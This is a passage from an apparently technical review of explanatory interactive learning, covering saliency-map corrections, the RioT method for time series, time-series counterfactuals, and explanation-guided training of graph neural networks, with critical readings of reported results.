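These experiments offer no guarantee about the next dataset. The closest mathematical results are for a simpler protocol, discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program labels a new image "zebra" and justifies this with an earlier image of a zebra. If the label is wrong, a teacher gives the right one, "horse", and names a feature that distinguishes the two images, such as the lack of stripes. Bar Oz and colleagues define the DFF dimension, which equals the smallest limit on mistakes that any deterministic program can guarantee when the teacher never errs. For example, if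 *R* groups of images each have a definition with at most *M* features, the best program makes at most *R* × *M* mistakes. In one constructed problem, feature feedback limits the program to a single mistake, while labels alone allow no finite limit. If the teacher can err, the guarantees become much weaker, and for some problems no program can make the average harm from those errors shrink towards zero over time. Unlike in XIL, the teacher gives feedback only when the label is wrong, so a classifier that correctly detects pneumonia by looking at the tag would never receive a correction.

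### A cleaner map is not always a better model

Ross and colleagues justify their loss by arguing that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then forcing the explanations to match expert knowledge should make the behaviour match it too. The main objection to XIL is that the explanations may not be faithful. Training reduces whatever quantity the developers put into the objective, so if they penalise the brightness of a map over the tag, training may darken that part of the map without making the model ignore the tag.

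This is impossible in the linear example, where the gradient is the weight, but easy in a more complex model. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to its score whenever the tag's brightness is above 0.5. For an X-ray with a tag of brightness 1, a tiny change in brightness doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the right-reason loss is too. Removing the tag still lowers the score by 2. Input gradients are faithful to the model only for very small changes, although Ross and colleagues describe them as necessarily faithful.

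In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tested whether improving one kind of map also improves others. They measured the percentage of the grey square that each map highlighted on the digit images. The last column combines three of the penalties, those on input gradients, Grad-CAM and influence functions.

| Explanation method | No correction | Penalty on input gradients | Three penalties combined |
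|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 27.9% |

The penalty removed all highlighting of the square from the maps it acted on and from a closely related type of map, but LIME still highlighted almost a third of the square. Combining the penalties improved the Grad-CAM results, but training took more computation and the LIME results improved little further. A developer who checked only the map used in training would overestimate how well the correction had worked.

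LIME may be at fault for the remaining highlights, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model still relied on wrong reasons. With the penalty on input gradients, the network got 98.8% of the test images right, the same share as a network trained without squares, even though the shades in the test images were random. A network that still relied heavily on the squares should have done worse. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, attribution methods also produced misleading maps for models that ignored the hospital's tag. It would help to know how much of the square LIME highlights for a network trained without squares.

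The skin lesion results are harder to interpret. Training with the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the highlighted share of the coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues take the better maps as evidence that the method worked. But the test photos did not contain the patches, so test accuracy could not show directly whether the network had stopped using the patches or whether only its Grad-CAM maps had changed.

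### Better localization without better faithfulness

In October 2026, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues examined this problem with brain scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained networks to distinguish three types of tumor, using 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumor in every image. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

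They compared ordinary training with a method called CGC, which adds a penalty if the saliency map doesn't move with the image. For example, flipping a scan from left to right should flip the map too. CGC does not use the tumor outlines or any other mask, and the researchers used the outlines only to evaluate the maps. The study is therefore about shaping explanations during training rather than about user feedback.

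Two of their measures assess localization, or how well the map coincides with the tumor. One is how often the map's brightest point lies inside the tumor's outline, and the other is the share of the map's total brightness that lies inside it. Three other measures assess faithfulness. The deletion test removes the pixels the map ranks as most important first and records the probability of the predicted class, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. The insertion test starts with a blank or degraded image and restores the most important pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. The third test removes whole regions instead of pixels.

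| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point inside the tumor | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of brightness inside the tumor | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization clearly improved, but one faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences in faithfulness were smaller than the typical variation between the five groups of patients. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report localization and faithfulness separately, and that an improvement in one is weak evidence about the other.

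Their results support that conclusion, at least for one dataset, one type of network and one explanation method, but they do not show that the network's reasoning stayed the same. Faithfulness measures how well a map reflects the network that produced it, and each network in the study had its own maps. If two maps are equally faithful and the second is brighter over the tumor, the second network may well rely more on the tumor. Since the brightest point still missed the tumor in almost two-thirds of cases, both networks probably used a lot of other information. Earlier researchers had found that the surrounding tissue and the choice of slice reveal the type of tumor in this dataset.

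### A test that could tell them apart

Researchers can test whether a correction changed the model or only its map by comparing the effect of removing the tag before and after retraining. Suppose that before retraining, removing the tag from new X-rays changes 90% of the "pneumonia" predictions. If the map no longer highlights the tag after retraining but removing the tag still changes 85% of them, the correction mostly affected the map. If removing it changes only 5%, the classifier has largely stopped relying on the tag.

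The test needs controls, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped. Researchers should also retrain a copy of the classifier with meaningless masks, since CDEP improved even when the feedback was useless. They should measure accuracy on X-rays from a new hospital, in case the classifier has replaced the tag with another shortcut.

Several of the experiments already meet part of this standard. The tests with grey squares randomised the shortcut, and Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background behind the leaves. In both cases the corrected networks did much better than the originals, so the objection applies mainly to studies whose only evidence is better maps, not to XIL in general. For the skin lesions, researchers could paste coloured patches onto photos that have none and see whether the predictions change.

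Defenders of XIL can also reply that CAIPI largely avoids the problem, because its altered copies train the model to give the right answer when the shortcut changes, whatever the map looks like. This is a good reason to train on such copies, but the final test should use different alterations, because a network trained on images with random noise in the corner might learn to ignore noise and still respond to a real tag.

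### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

Masks work best when a shortcut has a clear location. If it is spread across the X-ray, like the signs of which hospital the image came from in the study by Zech and colleagues, a radiologist can't mark the whole image as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks are hard to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean little to the user.

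Some researchers therefore let users correct concepts. For example, Friedrich and colleagues describe a user telling a model never to base its decision on the shape of a certain object. Teso and colleagues list several methods, including RRC and ProtoPDebug, in which the model explains its decision through high-level concepts. The user corrects how important each concept is, and training adds a loss based on the correction. The linear example already used concepts, because its inputs were a white patch and a tag. The radiologist could reject the tag once for all images instead of drawing a mask on each one.

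The objection about maps applies to concepts too, because a concept is something the network has learned to detect, and its label may be wrong. If the part of the network labeled "white patch" also responds to the tag, the classifier will still use the tag after she sets the importance of "tag" to zero. Removing the tag from the image would reveal this, because the "white patch" response would change even though the lung had not.

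## Time series: feedback on moments and on frequencies

A feedback mask works when a user can see a shortcut and draw around it. This is harder with a time series, a sequence of measurements such as a patient's heartbeat or the force inside a machine. The shortcut may be a faint oscillation that runs through the whole recording, so the user has no particular moment to mark. One research group therefore let users mark frequencies as well as moments.

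### Why curves are hard to explain

*Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) argues that people do not intuitively understand time series as they do images and text. Few people know, for example, what a force sensor's curve should look like. The paper cites an earlier evaluation in which non-experts could not make use of the freedom an interactive tool gave them to explore a time series classifier and form their own mental model of it.

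As alternatives to heat maps for long recordings with many channels, *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification* (2021) suggests summaries and written explanations.

Marti-Perez and colleagues studied a simpler remedy, replacing a detailed curve with a few straight lines (in one example, four lines for a curve with 24 points). They measured how often a classifier gave the simplified curve the same label as the original, and concluded that simplified curves are much better for interpretability. But matching labels don't show that people understand the simplified curves better. The classifier might also give both curves the same label for different reasons.

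### How Right on Time works

Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, adapted XIL to time series. Their method, RioT, explains predictions with integrated gradients. This technique starts from a baseline, such as a flat line, and gradually turns it into the real signal, averaging the model's gradient along the way. The attribution for time step *t* is

$$e_t = |x_t-\bar{x}_t|\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}_t}\,d\alpha, \qquad \tilde{x} = \bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}).$$

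Here *x* is the signal, $\bar{x}$ is the baseline, *f* is the model's output for the class it predicted, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real signal.

Integrated gradients can detect threshold effects that an ordinary input gradient misses, because the path from the baseline to the signal crosses the threshold.

A forecasting model predicts many future time steps at once, so RioT calculates an explanation for each step and averages them. This keeps the explanation readable, but positive and negative attributions can cancel out in the average.

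To explain frequencies, RioT uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites any series as a sum of regular waves. RioT applies it to the attributions rather than to the signal itself. For a series with *T* time steps, numbered from 0, the score for frequency *k* is

$$\hat{e}_k = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/T}.$$

Each score is a complex number, whose real and imaginary parts together describe the strength and timing of one wave. The user can mark time steps, frequencies or both, and training then minimises

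$$L = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_t (a_t e_t)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_k \left[(\hat{a}^{\text{re}}_k\,\text{Re}\,\hat{e}_k)^2 + (\hat{a}^{\text{im}}_k\,\text{Im}\,\hat{e}_k)^2\right],$$

where both penalties are averages over all the series in the training data. The feedback masks for time and frequency are $a$ and $\hat{a}$. The first penalty is the right-reason loss from the work on images with a different kind of attribution, while the second is new.

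### A worked example with four time steps

Suppose a signal has four time steps with the attributions (1, 0, 1, 0). The transform gives

$$\hat{e}_0 = 1+0+1+0 = 2, \qquad \hat{e}_1 = 1-0i-1+0i = 0,$$
$$\hat{e}_2 = 1-0+1-0 = 2, \qquad \hat{e}_3 = 1+0i-1-0i = 0,$$

or (2, 0, 2, 0). The third number belongs to the fastest wave, which alternates between up and down at every step. If the user marks that frequency, the penalty is 2² = 4.

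The mark does not apply to any particular time step. The model could avoid the penalty and still use all four time steps by spreading its attributions evenly, to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has the transform (2, 0, 0, 0). If the user had marked the first and third time steps instead, the model could remove the penalty only by bringing its attributions at those two steps to zero.

However, a model does not always rely on a rhythm that appears in its attributions. For example, if a model adds up its four inputs, its attributions for the signal (1, 0, 1, 0) with a baseline of zeros are again (1, 0, 1, 0), so the frequency explanation highlights the alternation. But the alternation makes no difference to this model, because flattening the signal to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) leaves the sum at 2. A user who marked the third frequency would be correcting a fault that does not exist. Tests on signals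 without the shortcut are therefore again better evidence than a changed explanation.

### Tests with added shortcuts

Kraus and colleagues ran such tests on four public classification datasets. They added a shortcut to the training data but not to the test data. In one version, a short wave replaced part of each series, with a different wave for each class. In the other, a faint wave ran through the entire series. The table gives the test accuracy of one of their two networks.

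| Dataset | No shortcut | Shortcut in time | With time feedback | Shortcut in frequency | With frequency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 99% | 74% | 93% | 87% | 90% |
| FordA | 91% | 71% | 84% | 73% | 83% |
| FordB | 76% | 63% | 68% | 60% | 65% |
| Sleep | 62% | 10% | 54% | 27% | 45% |

Feedback helped in every case, although this network's accuracy never fully recovered. The second network did better and sometimes matched a model trained without the shortcut.

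The researchers then added both kinds of shortcut to the sleep data. Without feedback, the network classified 10% of the test series correctly. Time feedback raised this to 24%, frequency feedback lowered it to 4%, and the two together raised it to 48%. With frequency feedback alone, the network still classified all the training series correctly, presumably because it could use the time shortcut. Correcting one shortcut may therefore not help if the model can use another that works just as well.

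Kraus and colleagues say they report balanced accuracy, but the lowest scores are oddly low for that measure. Every dataset had fewer than ten classes, so a network that always predicted the same class should score at least 11%. Perhaps the figures for the sleep data are ordinary accuracy, and the network was predicting one rare class for almost every input.

For forecasting, the researchers created the shortcut by copying some of the future values into the input. On a dataset of energy measurements, this raised one model's squared error on clean test data from 0.26 to 1.19. Time feedback reduced the error to 0.52.

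In all these tests, the researchers chose the strength of the penalties using validation data that did not contain the shortcut. Real users may not have such data, and those who do could also stop training when accuracy on it stops improving. Kraus and colleagues tried this on Fault Detection A with the shortcut in time. Early stopping raised the first network's accuracy from 74% to 91%, close to the 93% with feedback. The second network reached only 67% with early stopping, compared with 98% with feedback, and feedback was also clearly better in most of the other comparisons.

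### The factory press

For a more realistic test, Kraus and colleagues recorded the force in an industrial press that shapes metal parts. The dataset contains 2,264 strokes at speeds from 80 to 225 strokes per minute. To produce defects, they altered the springs that hold the metal in place, which made the parts burst and tear. The task was to recognise defective strokes from the force curve.

The shortcut was speed, which did not affect the quality of the parts but changed friction and therefore the shape of the curve. An expert identified four regions that varied with speed: where the holding plates touch down, where the punch starts to shape the metal, where it finishes, and where the plates lift off. Together they cover about 27% of the curve.

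The shortcut, stroke speed, was physically real, but the researchers arranged its correlation with the label. In the training data, all normal strokes were slow and all defective ones were fast. The test data reversed this, so a network that judged by speed alone would have got every test stroke wrong.

Without feedback, the network reached 66% accuracy, so it must have learned something about defects as well as speed. Its explanations highlighted the two middle regions. When the researchers penalised those two, accuracy rose to 78%, but the new explanations showed that the network still relied on misleading parts of the curve. Penalising all four regions raised accuracy to 82%. In work on skin lesions, removing one shortcut similarly led researchers to notice another.

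The increase from 78% to 82% is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the value of the extra feedback is uncertain. A network trained without the shortcut reached 95%, but its training and test strokes were also different, so the remaining gap is not purely due to speed. Some of the gap might come from the feedback itself. The marked regions include the start of the shaping step, where a tear could plausibly leave a trace, and a mask cannot remove the effect of speed there while keeping the effect of a tear.

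### Sparse and mistaken feedback

An expert would not want to mark thousands of curves, so Kraus and colleagues tested masks on only some of the training series. On Fault Detection A, masks for 5% of the series raised accuracy from 74% to 88%, compared with 93% when every affected series had one. On the sleep data, masks for 5% were practically as good as full feedback (53% versus 54%). For the energy forecasts, they reduced the error from 1.19 to 0.60, compared with 0.52 with full feedback.

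They also replaced some of the correct marks with random ones. With up to 10% wrong feedback, performance declined only slightly.

These results are encouraging about the amount of feedback, but less so about its quality. An expert chose the regions for the press data, but the researchers generated all the other masks automatically from the shortcuts they had added. Random errors tend to average out because they differ from one series to the next, whereas a person who misunderstands a signal will probably make the same mistake every time. A doctor who wrongly believed that one part of a heartbeat was irrelevant, for example, might mark it in every recording.

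### Counterfactuals that could not happen

A counterfactual explanation shows the user a second curve instead of attributions. Searching for the smallest change that alters the output works reasonably well for a loan application, where income can change while age stays the same. But neighbouring values in a time series depend on each other, so raising a single point in a heart recording may create a spike that no heart could produce.

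Spreading the change over more points does not necessarily help. Changing one point by 1 may be impossible, and changing 100 points by 0.1 each may look like noise, but both changes give the same standard (Euclidean) distance from the original, because √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) reviews the methods researchers have developed in response. One of the earliest, Native Guide, finds a similar series with a different label and copies a segment from it, so at least the new segment is realistic. Evolutionary methods generate many candidates, combine the best ones and repeat. Other methods search within a compressed representation that a network learned from real signals. In the review's own tests, some evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could change more than 70% of the points by tiny amounts.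 But evolutionary methods can take minutes or hours to explain one prediction.

### Explanation or advice

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues argued in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (December 2025) that most existing methods have a "temporal blind spot". Their main concern was counterfactuals that people treat as advice. For example, when an app for people with diabetes predicts dangerously high blood sugar, a counterfactual might lower the reading at one moment and leave the later ones unchanged. But if the patient had eaten fewer carbohydrates, the later readings would have changed too.

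Chukwu and colleagues suggest changing the input at one point, modelling how the change affects the rest of the series, and then checking the prediction. They also want designers to ask who the user is and what that person can change. A patient can walk more, for example, but cannot directly change the shape of a heartbeat. They add that advice should still work if someone follows it imperfectly. They concede that the necessary causal knowledge may not be available, and they question whether counterfactuals are the right tool for advice.

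To support their case, they generated counterfactuals with four methods and added random noise. On a dataset of heart recordings, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two of the methods kept the intended label when the noise was 0.4 times the signal's standard deviation. With three times as much noise, the classifier still labeled more than 65% of the original recordings correctly.

This is a problem for advice, but not a surprising one, because methods that look for the smallest change tend to stop just after the label flips, where a little noise can flip it back. The test also does not check whether the counterfactuals were physically possible, which was the main complaint. The most robust method, CoMTE, replaces whole channels with channels from another example. Since these recordings had only one channel, CoMTE replaced the whole recording with a different one. The resulting counterfactual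 is realistic and stable, but it reveals little about which part of the original mattered.

Realism also matters more for advice than for explaining a model, which requires only faithfulness. An engineer investigating the press could splice the slow touchdown of the plates into the curve of a fast stroke. No press would produce that curve, but if the prediction changed from "defective" to "normal", she would have good reason to suspect that the network relied on speed.

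### Gaps in the research on counterfactuals

Schlegel and Seidl agree with much of this criticism and list several gaps:

- Users: few studies test whether counterfactuals help doctors or engineers make better decisions.
- Causes: most methods ignore what causes what, and do not plan a series of actions over time.
- Long-range patterns: few methods make sure that a counterfactual preserves seasons or trends.
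- Speed: many methods may be too slow for long recordings or live monitoring.
- Robustness: researchers rarely report how much noise a counterfactual can tolerate.
- Evaluation: papers use different measures, so it is hard to compare their methods.

They propose interactive tools in which users mark the segments they can change, and the method adapts its counterfactuals to those marks. The marks would change only the explanation, whereas RioT uses its masks to retrain the model.

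### What people learn from examples

An overview of a model's behaviour is sometimes a better starting point than a single prediction. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) argues that users need such an overview to guide them to the details. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of overview on people. Their method selects a handful of examples that show a model's predictions next to what really happened.

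The user first decides what makes an example important by choosing from three scores, which measure steep trends, values outside the normal range and sudden changes of direction. An intensive care doctor might use all three, while someone studying share prices could drop the second because shares have no normal range. The method then builds a summary from the highest-scoring examples by repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already in it.

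In the main study, 103 students from technical subjects saw six examples of a model's share price predictions. They then looked at new price curves and chose which of three predictions came from the same model, which is close to a test of simulatability. Students whose examples came from INSIGHTS were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those whose examples came from an existing method called ProtoDash. Guessing would give 33%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). No group went without examples, so it is unclear how much either set helped. The model just repeated the previous price with some noise, and a realistic one would be harder to learn from six examples.

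The researchers also interviewed three intensive care clinicians about a model that predicts heart rate. The clinicians commented on more kinds of model behaviour when they saw INSIGHTS summaries than when they saw ProtoDash or random examples. One correctly noticed that the model relied heavily on the three most recent measurements. Such an observation could start a feedback loop, but the study gave the clinicians no way to correct the model. The clinicians also wanted to know which inputs had influenced particular predictions, so examples alone were not enough. All three called the model good whichever summary they saw, including the random one, which suggests that their trust did not depend much on the quality of the explanation.

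### Several signals at once

Intensive care monitors record heart rate, breathing, oxygen and blood pressure together, but most of this research studies one signal at a time. Kraus and colleagues tested RioT only on single signals and name multiple channels as a next step. Eini Porat and colleagues name the same next step, because without it their scores would treat each channel separately and miss interactions between channels.

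Counterfactual methods have made more progress. CoMTE looks for a small set of channels to replace, which can show an engineer what sensor mattered. Other methods change all the channels together. Schlegel and Seidl point out that changing one variable in a real system may require coordinated changes in others, and that most methods do not guarantee this coordination. For example, a counterfactual might lower a patient's oxygen level without changing her breathing.

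When a time series has several channels, a mask over separate measurements also cannot express an objection to the relation between channels. Suppose a finger sensor sometimes slips, so that the pulse and oxygen readings drop together, and a model learns to treat the joint drop as a sign of illness. A clinician who objects to the model's use of the joint drop could mark both stretches as irrelevant, but either reading might matter on its own.

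## Graphs: telling a network which nodes to ignore

A graph represents things as nodes and the connections between them as edges. In the graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Because a graph lists its connections explicitly, it may be well suited to letting users object to a particular one.

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a few numbers for each node, such as a code for the type of atom in a molecule. Each layer updates every node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours, so after three layers an atom's numbers reflect atoms up to three bonds away. To classify the whole molecule, the network can average the numbers of all the atoms and calculate a prediction from the result.

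*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a molecule that a network predicts to be mutagenic, meaning it causes genetic mutations. The true cause is nitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms attached to a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). An ideal explanation would be a subgraph with just these atoms and the bonds between them.

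Explanations of GNNs are often hard to read. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (Musiał, Zieliński and Danel, 2025) points out that many methods score single atoms or bonds, while chemists think in fragments such as rings and side chains. Every layer also mixes information from neighbouring atoms, so a high score on a carbon atom might be due to the nitro group next to it.

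### Several explanations for one prediction

Tan and colleagues distinguish sufficient subgraphs, which give the same prediction on their own, from necessary ones, whose removal changes the prediction. Searching only for sufficient subgraphs can produce explanations that are too large, since the whole molecule is always sufficient, while searching only for necessary ones can produce explanations that are too small. In the example, removing three bonds breaks up the nitrobenzene and changes the prediction, but those bonds don't show a chemist the whole structure. Their method, CF², therefore looks for a small subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary.

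There may still be no single correct explanation. Suppose a molecule contains two copies of nitrobenzene and the network needs only one to predict "mutagenic". Either copy is sufficient, but removing one doesn't change the prediction, so a necessary explanation has to include parts of both. If the repeated pattern were a shortcut and the explanation showed only one copy, a user giving feedback would mark that copy and leave the other unmarked.

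Chemists also care about more than the prediction. According to *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), several chemists preferred a counterfactual from CF² because it removed the entire nitro group. Counterfactuals for molecules were often chemically impossible, like the physiologically impossible heart recordings.

### Checking an explanation

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) warns that judging explanations by eye is slow and not fully reliable, because usually nobody knows the correct explanation. A common alternative is to remove the atoms that an explanation highlights and see whether the prediction changes. But Musiał and colleagues note that what remains is unlike any molecule in the training data, so the network's output may change for that reason alone.

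Researchers can avoid some of this with tasks where the correct explanation is known. If the task is to detect phosphorus, for example, the explanation should highlight the phosphorus atom. Musiał and colleagues tried six existing methods on seven such tasks and measured how often a relevant atom scored higher than an irrelevant one. Guessing would score 0.5. *GNNExplainer* (2019), one of the first methods designed for GNNs, scored between 0.49 and 0.54 on every task, even though the network it was explaining was very accurate. Integrated gradients, the technique that RioT uses, scored 1.00 for detecting single atoms but only 0.36 for counting rings.

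An accurate explanation can still score low if the network got the right answer for a partly wrong reason. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) suggests this may have happened with a network whose explanations differed from the patterns that defined the classes. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), which introduced the seven tasks, checks for this in small molecules by calculating exactly how the output changes when each combination of atoms is removed. The relevant atoms ranked highest in single-atom tasks (a score of 1.00). In a task involving complex patterns that interfere with many laboratory tests, the average score was only 0.77 and the lowest was 0.10. Because the calculation was exact, either the network relied partly on other atoms or its outputs for incomplete molecules were unreliable.

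### How XIGL uses a correction

*GNNExplainer* already listed correcting a model's systematic mistakes as a reason for explaining the model. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for making such corrections, called XIGL, which applies explanatory interactive learning to graphs. The expert's feedback mask covers nodes instead of pixels and marks both the nodes the network should rely on and those it should ignore.

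Like the original right-reason loss, XIGL's loss uses input gradients, but it divides by their total:

$$L = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is the gradient for node *j*, and $e_j$ is 1 if the node is relevant and 0 if it is not. Suppose a graph has four nodes with gradients (3, 1, 1, 1), and nodes 1 and 4 are irrelevant. The penalty before multiplying by λ is

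$$\frac{3^2+1^2}{3^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 0.83.$$

If training makes the network rely more on node 2, so that the gradients become (1, 3, 1, 1), the penalty falls to 2/12, or about 0.17.

Without the denominator, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every gradient, including those on relevant nodes. Halving the first set of gradients would cut the numerator from 10 to 2.5 and the denominator from 12 to 3, so the ratio would stay at 10/12 and the penalty would not fall.

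The ratio also has a weakness, because it limits the shortcut's share of the gradients but not the size of the shortcut's gradients. With gradients of (3, 9, 9, 1), the penalty is 10/172, or about 0.06, although the network is as sensitive to node 1 as before. The loss can therefore fall simply because the network uses the right nodes more. In tests of HINT on images, using the right parts of the input more was not enough to stop a network from using a shortcut.

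It also requires the expert to know more. XIGL treats every node outside the relevant subgraph as irrelevant, so she has to know which nodes matter, not just recognise a shortcut. Younesian and colleagues reply that she doesn't need to know the true cause, as long as she can steer the network away from obvious shortcuts. She also marks only nodes, so she still cannot object to a relation, such as the bond between two atoms that are both relevant.

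### Choosing which graphs to correct

An expert's time is expensive, so it matters which graphs she sees. Younesian and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them:

- at random
- graphs with the most uncertain predictions, a standard approach
- graphs whose explanations are most spread out over the nodes
- graphs whose explanations are most concentrated on a few nodes.

For the last two, they convert the gradients into positive shares $p_i$ that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. For a graph with *n* nodes, it is

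$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}.$$

Four equal shares give the maximum of 1, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12.

It makes sense to have experts review the explanations that look most certain, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and a shortcut is often simpler than the real cause. If a network relies on one purple node to predict the answer, its explanation will be highly concentrated on that node, just as an accurate saliency map for the tag-reliant X-ray classifier would be bright in one corner. A network whose explanation is spread over many nodes may not have learned a shortcut yet.

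This is only a rule of thumb, because a network that correctly detects phosphorus should also have a concentrated explanation, and a shortcut that involves many nodes could have a spread-out one.

### What the corrections achieved

Younesian and colleagues tested XIGL on two datasets. The first had 1,000 random graphs with coloured nodes, each with one of two small tree-shaped patterns attached. The pattern determined the label, but in the training graphs the colour of an added node, purple or cyan, also predicted it. The researchers made this shortcut very strong by giving the node's colour a value of 100 instead of 1. The second dataset contained handwritten digits converted into graphs of small image patches. Two corner patches had a colour that matched the digit in training but was random in the test.

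The researchers first gave the network the correct explanation for every training graph. The table shows the average and standard deviation of test accuracy over five runs for four common types of GNN. Guessing would give 50% on the coloured graphs and about 10% on the digits.

| Network | Coloured graphs, no corrections | Coloured graphs, corrected | Digits, no corrections | Digits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
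| GCN | 60.4% ± 11.4 | 71.2% ± 20.7 | 26.3% ± 12.6 | 30.6% ± 2.9 |
| GIN | 52.9% ± 4.2 | 74.2% ± 21.2 | – | 33.4% ± 1.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8% ± 14.2 | 70.5% ± 17.8 | 31.5% ± 6.9 | 30.7% ± 1.9 |
| GAT | 50.9% ± 4.2 | 74.3% ± 18.7 | 22.6% ± 3.9 | 25.3% ± 9.4 |

(The missing value appears in the paper as 0.20%, far worse than guessing. It may be a fraction printed as a percentage.)

On the coloured graphs, the four networks improved by 11 to 23 percentage points. Together, these gains are unlikely to be luck, but the results varied widely from run to run. For GIN, three runs at 90% and two at 50% would produce roughly the average and spread in the table, so the corrections may work well in some runs and hardly at all in others. On the digits, GraphSAGE did not improve, and the gains for GCN and GAT were small compared with the variation between runs.

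The networks without corrections might also have done better with early stopping, which rescued one network in the RioT experiments. Younesian and colleagues left it out so that reliance on the shortcut would be easier to see. They also did not report results for networks trained without a shortcut, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the corrections repaired.

The next experiment limited corrections to 110 of the 700 coloured training graphs and 510 of the digit graphs. This table shows the results averaged over the four networks and how often each way of choosing graphs came first across the eight combinations of network and dataset.

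| Graphs chosen | Coloured graphs | Digits | Times best |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.9% | 28.0% | 2 |
| Most uncertain predictions | 63.0% | 24.3% | 2 |
| Most spread-out explanations | 58.9% | 28.7% | 1 |
| Most concentrated explanations | 59.3% | 28.3% | 3 |

Younesian and colleagues say that choosing the most concentrated explanations succeeded most consistently. The averages give this claim little support, because random choice did about equally well on both datasets and was best for GIN on both. Individual results also had standard deviations of up to 27 points. The result on the coloured graphs may be weak because this experiment used up to 25 purple or cyan nodes per graph instead of one. The network could then rely on many nodes at once, and the explanation would not look concentrated.

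The researchers also describe the loss of accuracy from correcting fewer graphs as relatively small. That is fair for most of the digit results, but GAT's accuracy on the coloured graphs fell from 74.3% with full corrections to between 50.1% and 60.4% with fewer. Even this comparison is uncertain because the number of shortcut nodes changed too.

The "expert" markings on these graphs came from the correct answers, which the researchers knew from how the datasets were built. No person marked any of the graphs. The researchers leave real-world data and the faithfulness of the explanations to future work.

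### Learning to reproduce given explanations

An older system, *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022), also learned from correct explanations, but without a shortcut in the data. It is a GNN that produces an explanation alongside each prediction. It gives every node and edge an importance between 0 and 1, and weights the nodes by importance when it combines them into a prediction. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation, but people may still misinterpret it.

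MEGAN can also produce separate explanations for and against a prediction. This helps with a property like solubility in water, which some parts of a molecule increase and others reduce. A single importance score would highlight both kinds of parts without distinguishing them.

Teufel and colleagues tested MEGAN on 5,000 artificial graphs in which red patterns raised the target value and blue ones lowered it. With a single explanation per graph, MEGAN ranked relevant nodes above irrelevant ones 82% of the time when it was trained only on the target values. Training it on the correct explanations as well raised this to 98% for nodes, and from 79% to 99% for edges.

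Predictions improved less. The share of the variation in the target that MEGAN could predict rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in this experiment, averaged over 25 runs. In a second experiment, with separate explanations for and against, it was 0.95 with or without the correct explanations. However, the version without them had an extra training step that encouraged it to separate the red patterns from the blue ones. That step may have taught it what the explanations would have, or there may have been little room for improvement.

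Teufel and colleagues leave open when human explanations improve predictions. Explanations may help most when a shortcut predicts the labels as well as the real cause does. MEGAN's graphs had no shortcut, so the model could learn almost everything from the target values alone. The gains on XIGL's coloured graphs fit this idea, but the weak results on the digits show that a shortcut in the data does not guarantee a large benefit.

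### What chemists choose

For real molecules, somebody has to supply the correct explanation. Musiał and colleagues asked people with at least a master's degree in chemistry to choose among explanations for 19 molecules. One explanation came from the researchers' own network, SEAL, which divides a molecule into fragments, calculates a contribution for each and adds them up. The others came from seven existing methods, according to the paper, or were random atoms or fragments. Participants chose SEAL's explanation most often for 14 of the 19 molecules.

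The chemists did not know which method had produced each explanation, and the random fragments helped check whether they just preferred whole fragments. But the question was which atoms contribute most to the molecule's solubility, not which atoms the network relied on, so the votes are weak evidence about faithfulness. The description of the study also omits the number of chemists, which makes the result's reliability hard to judge.

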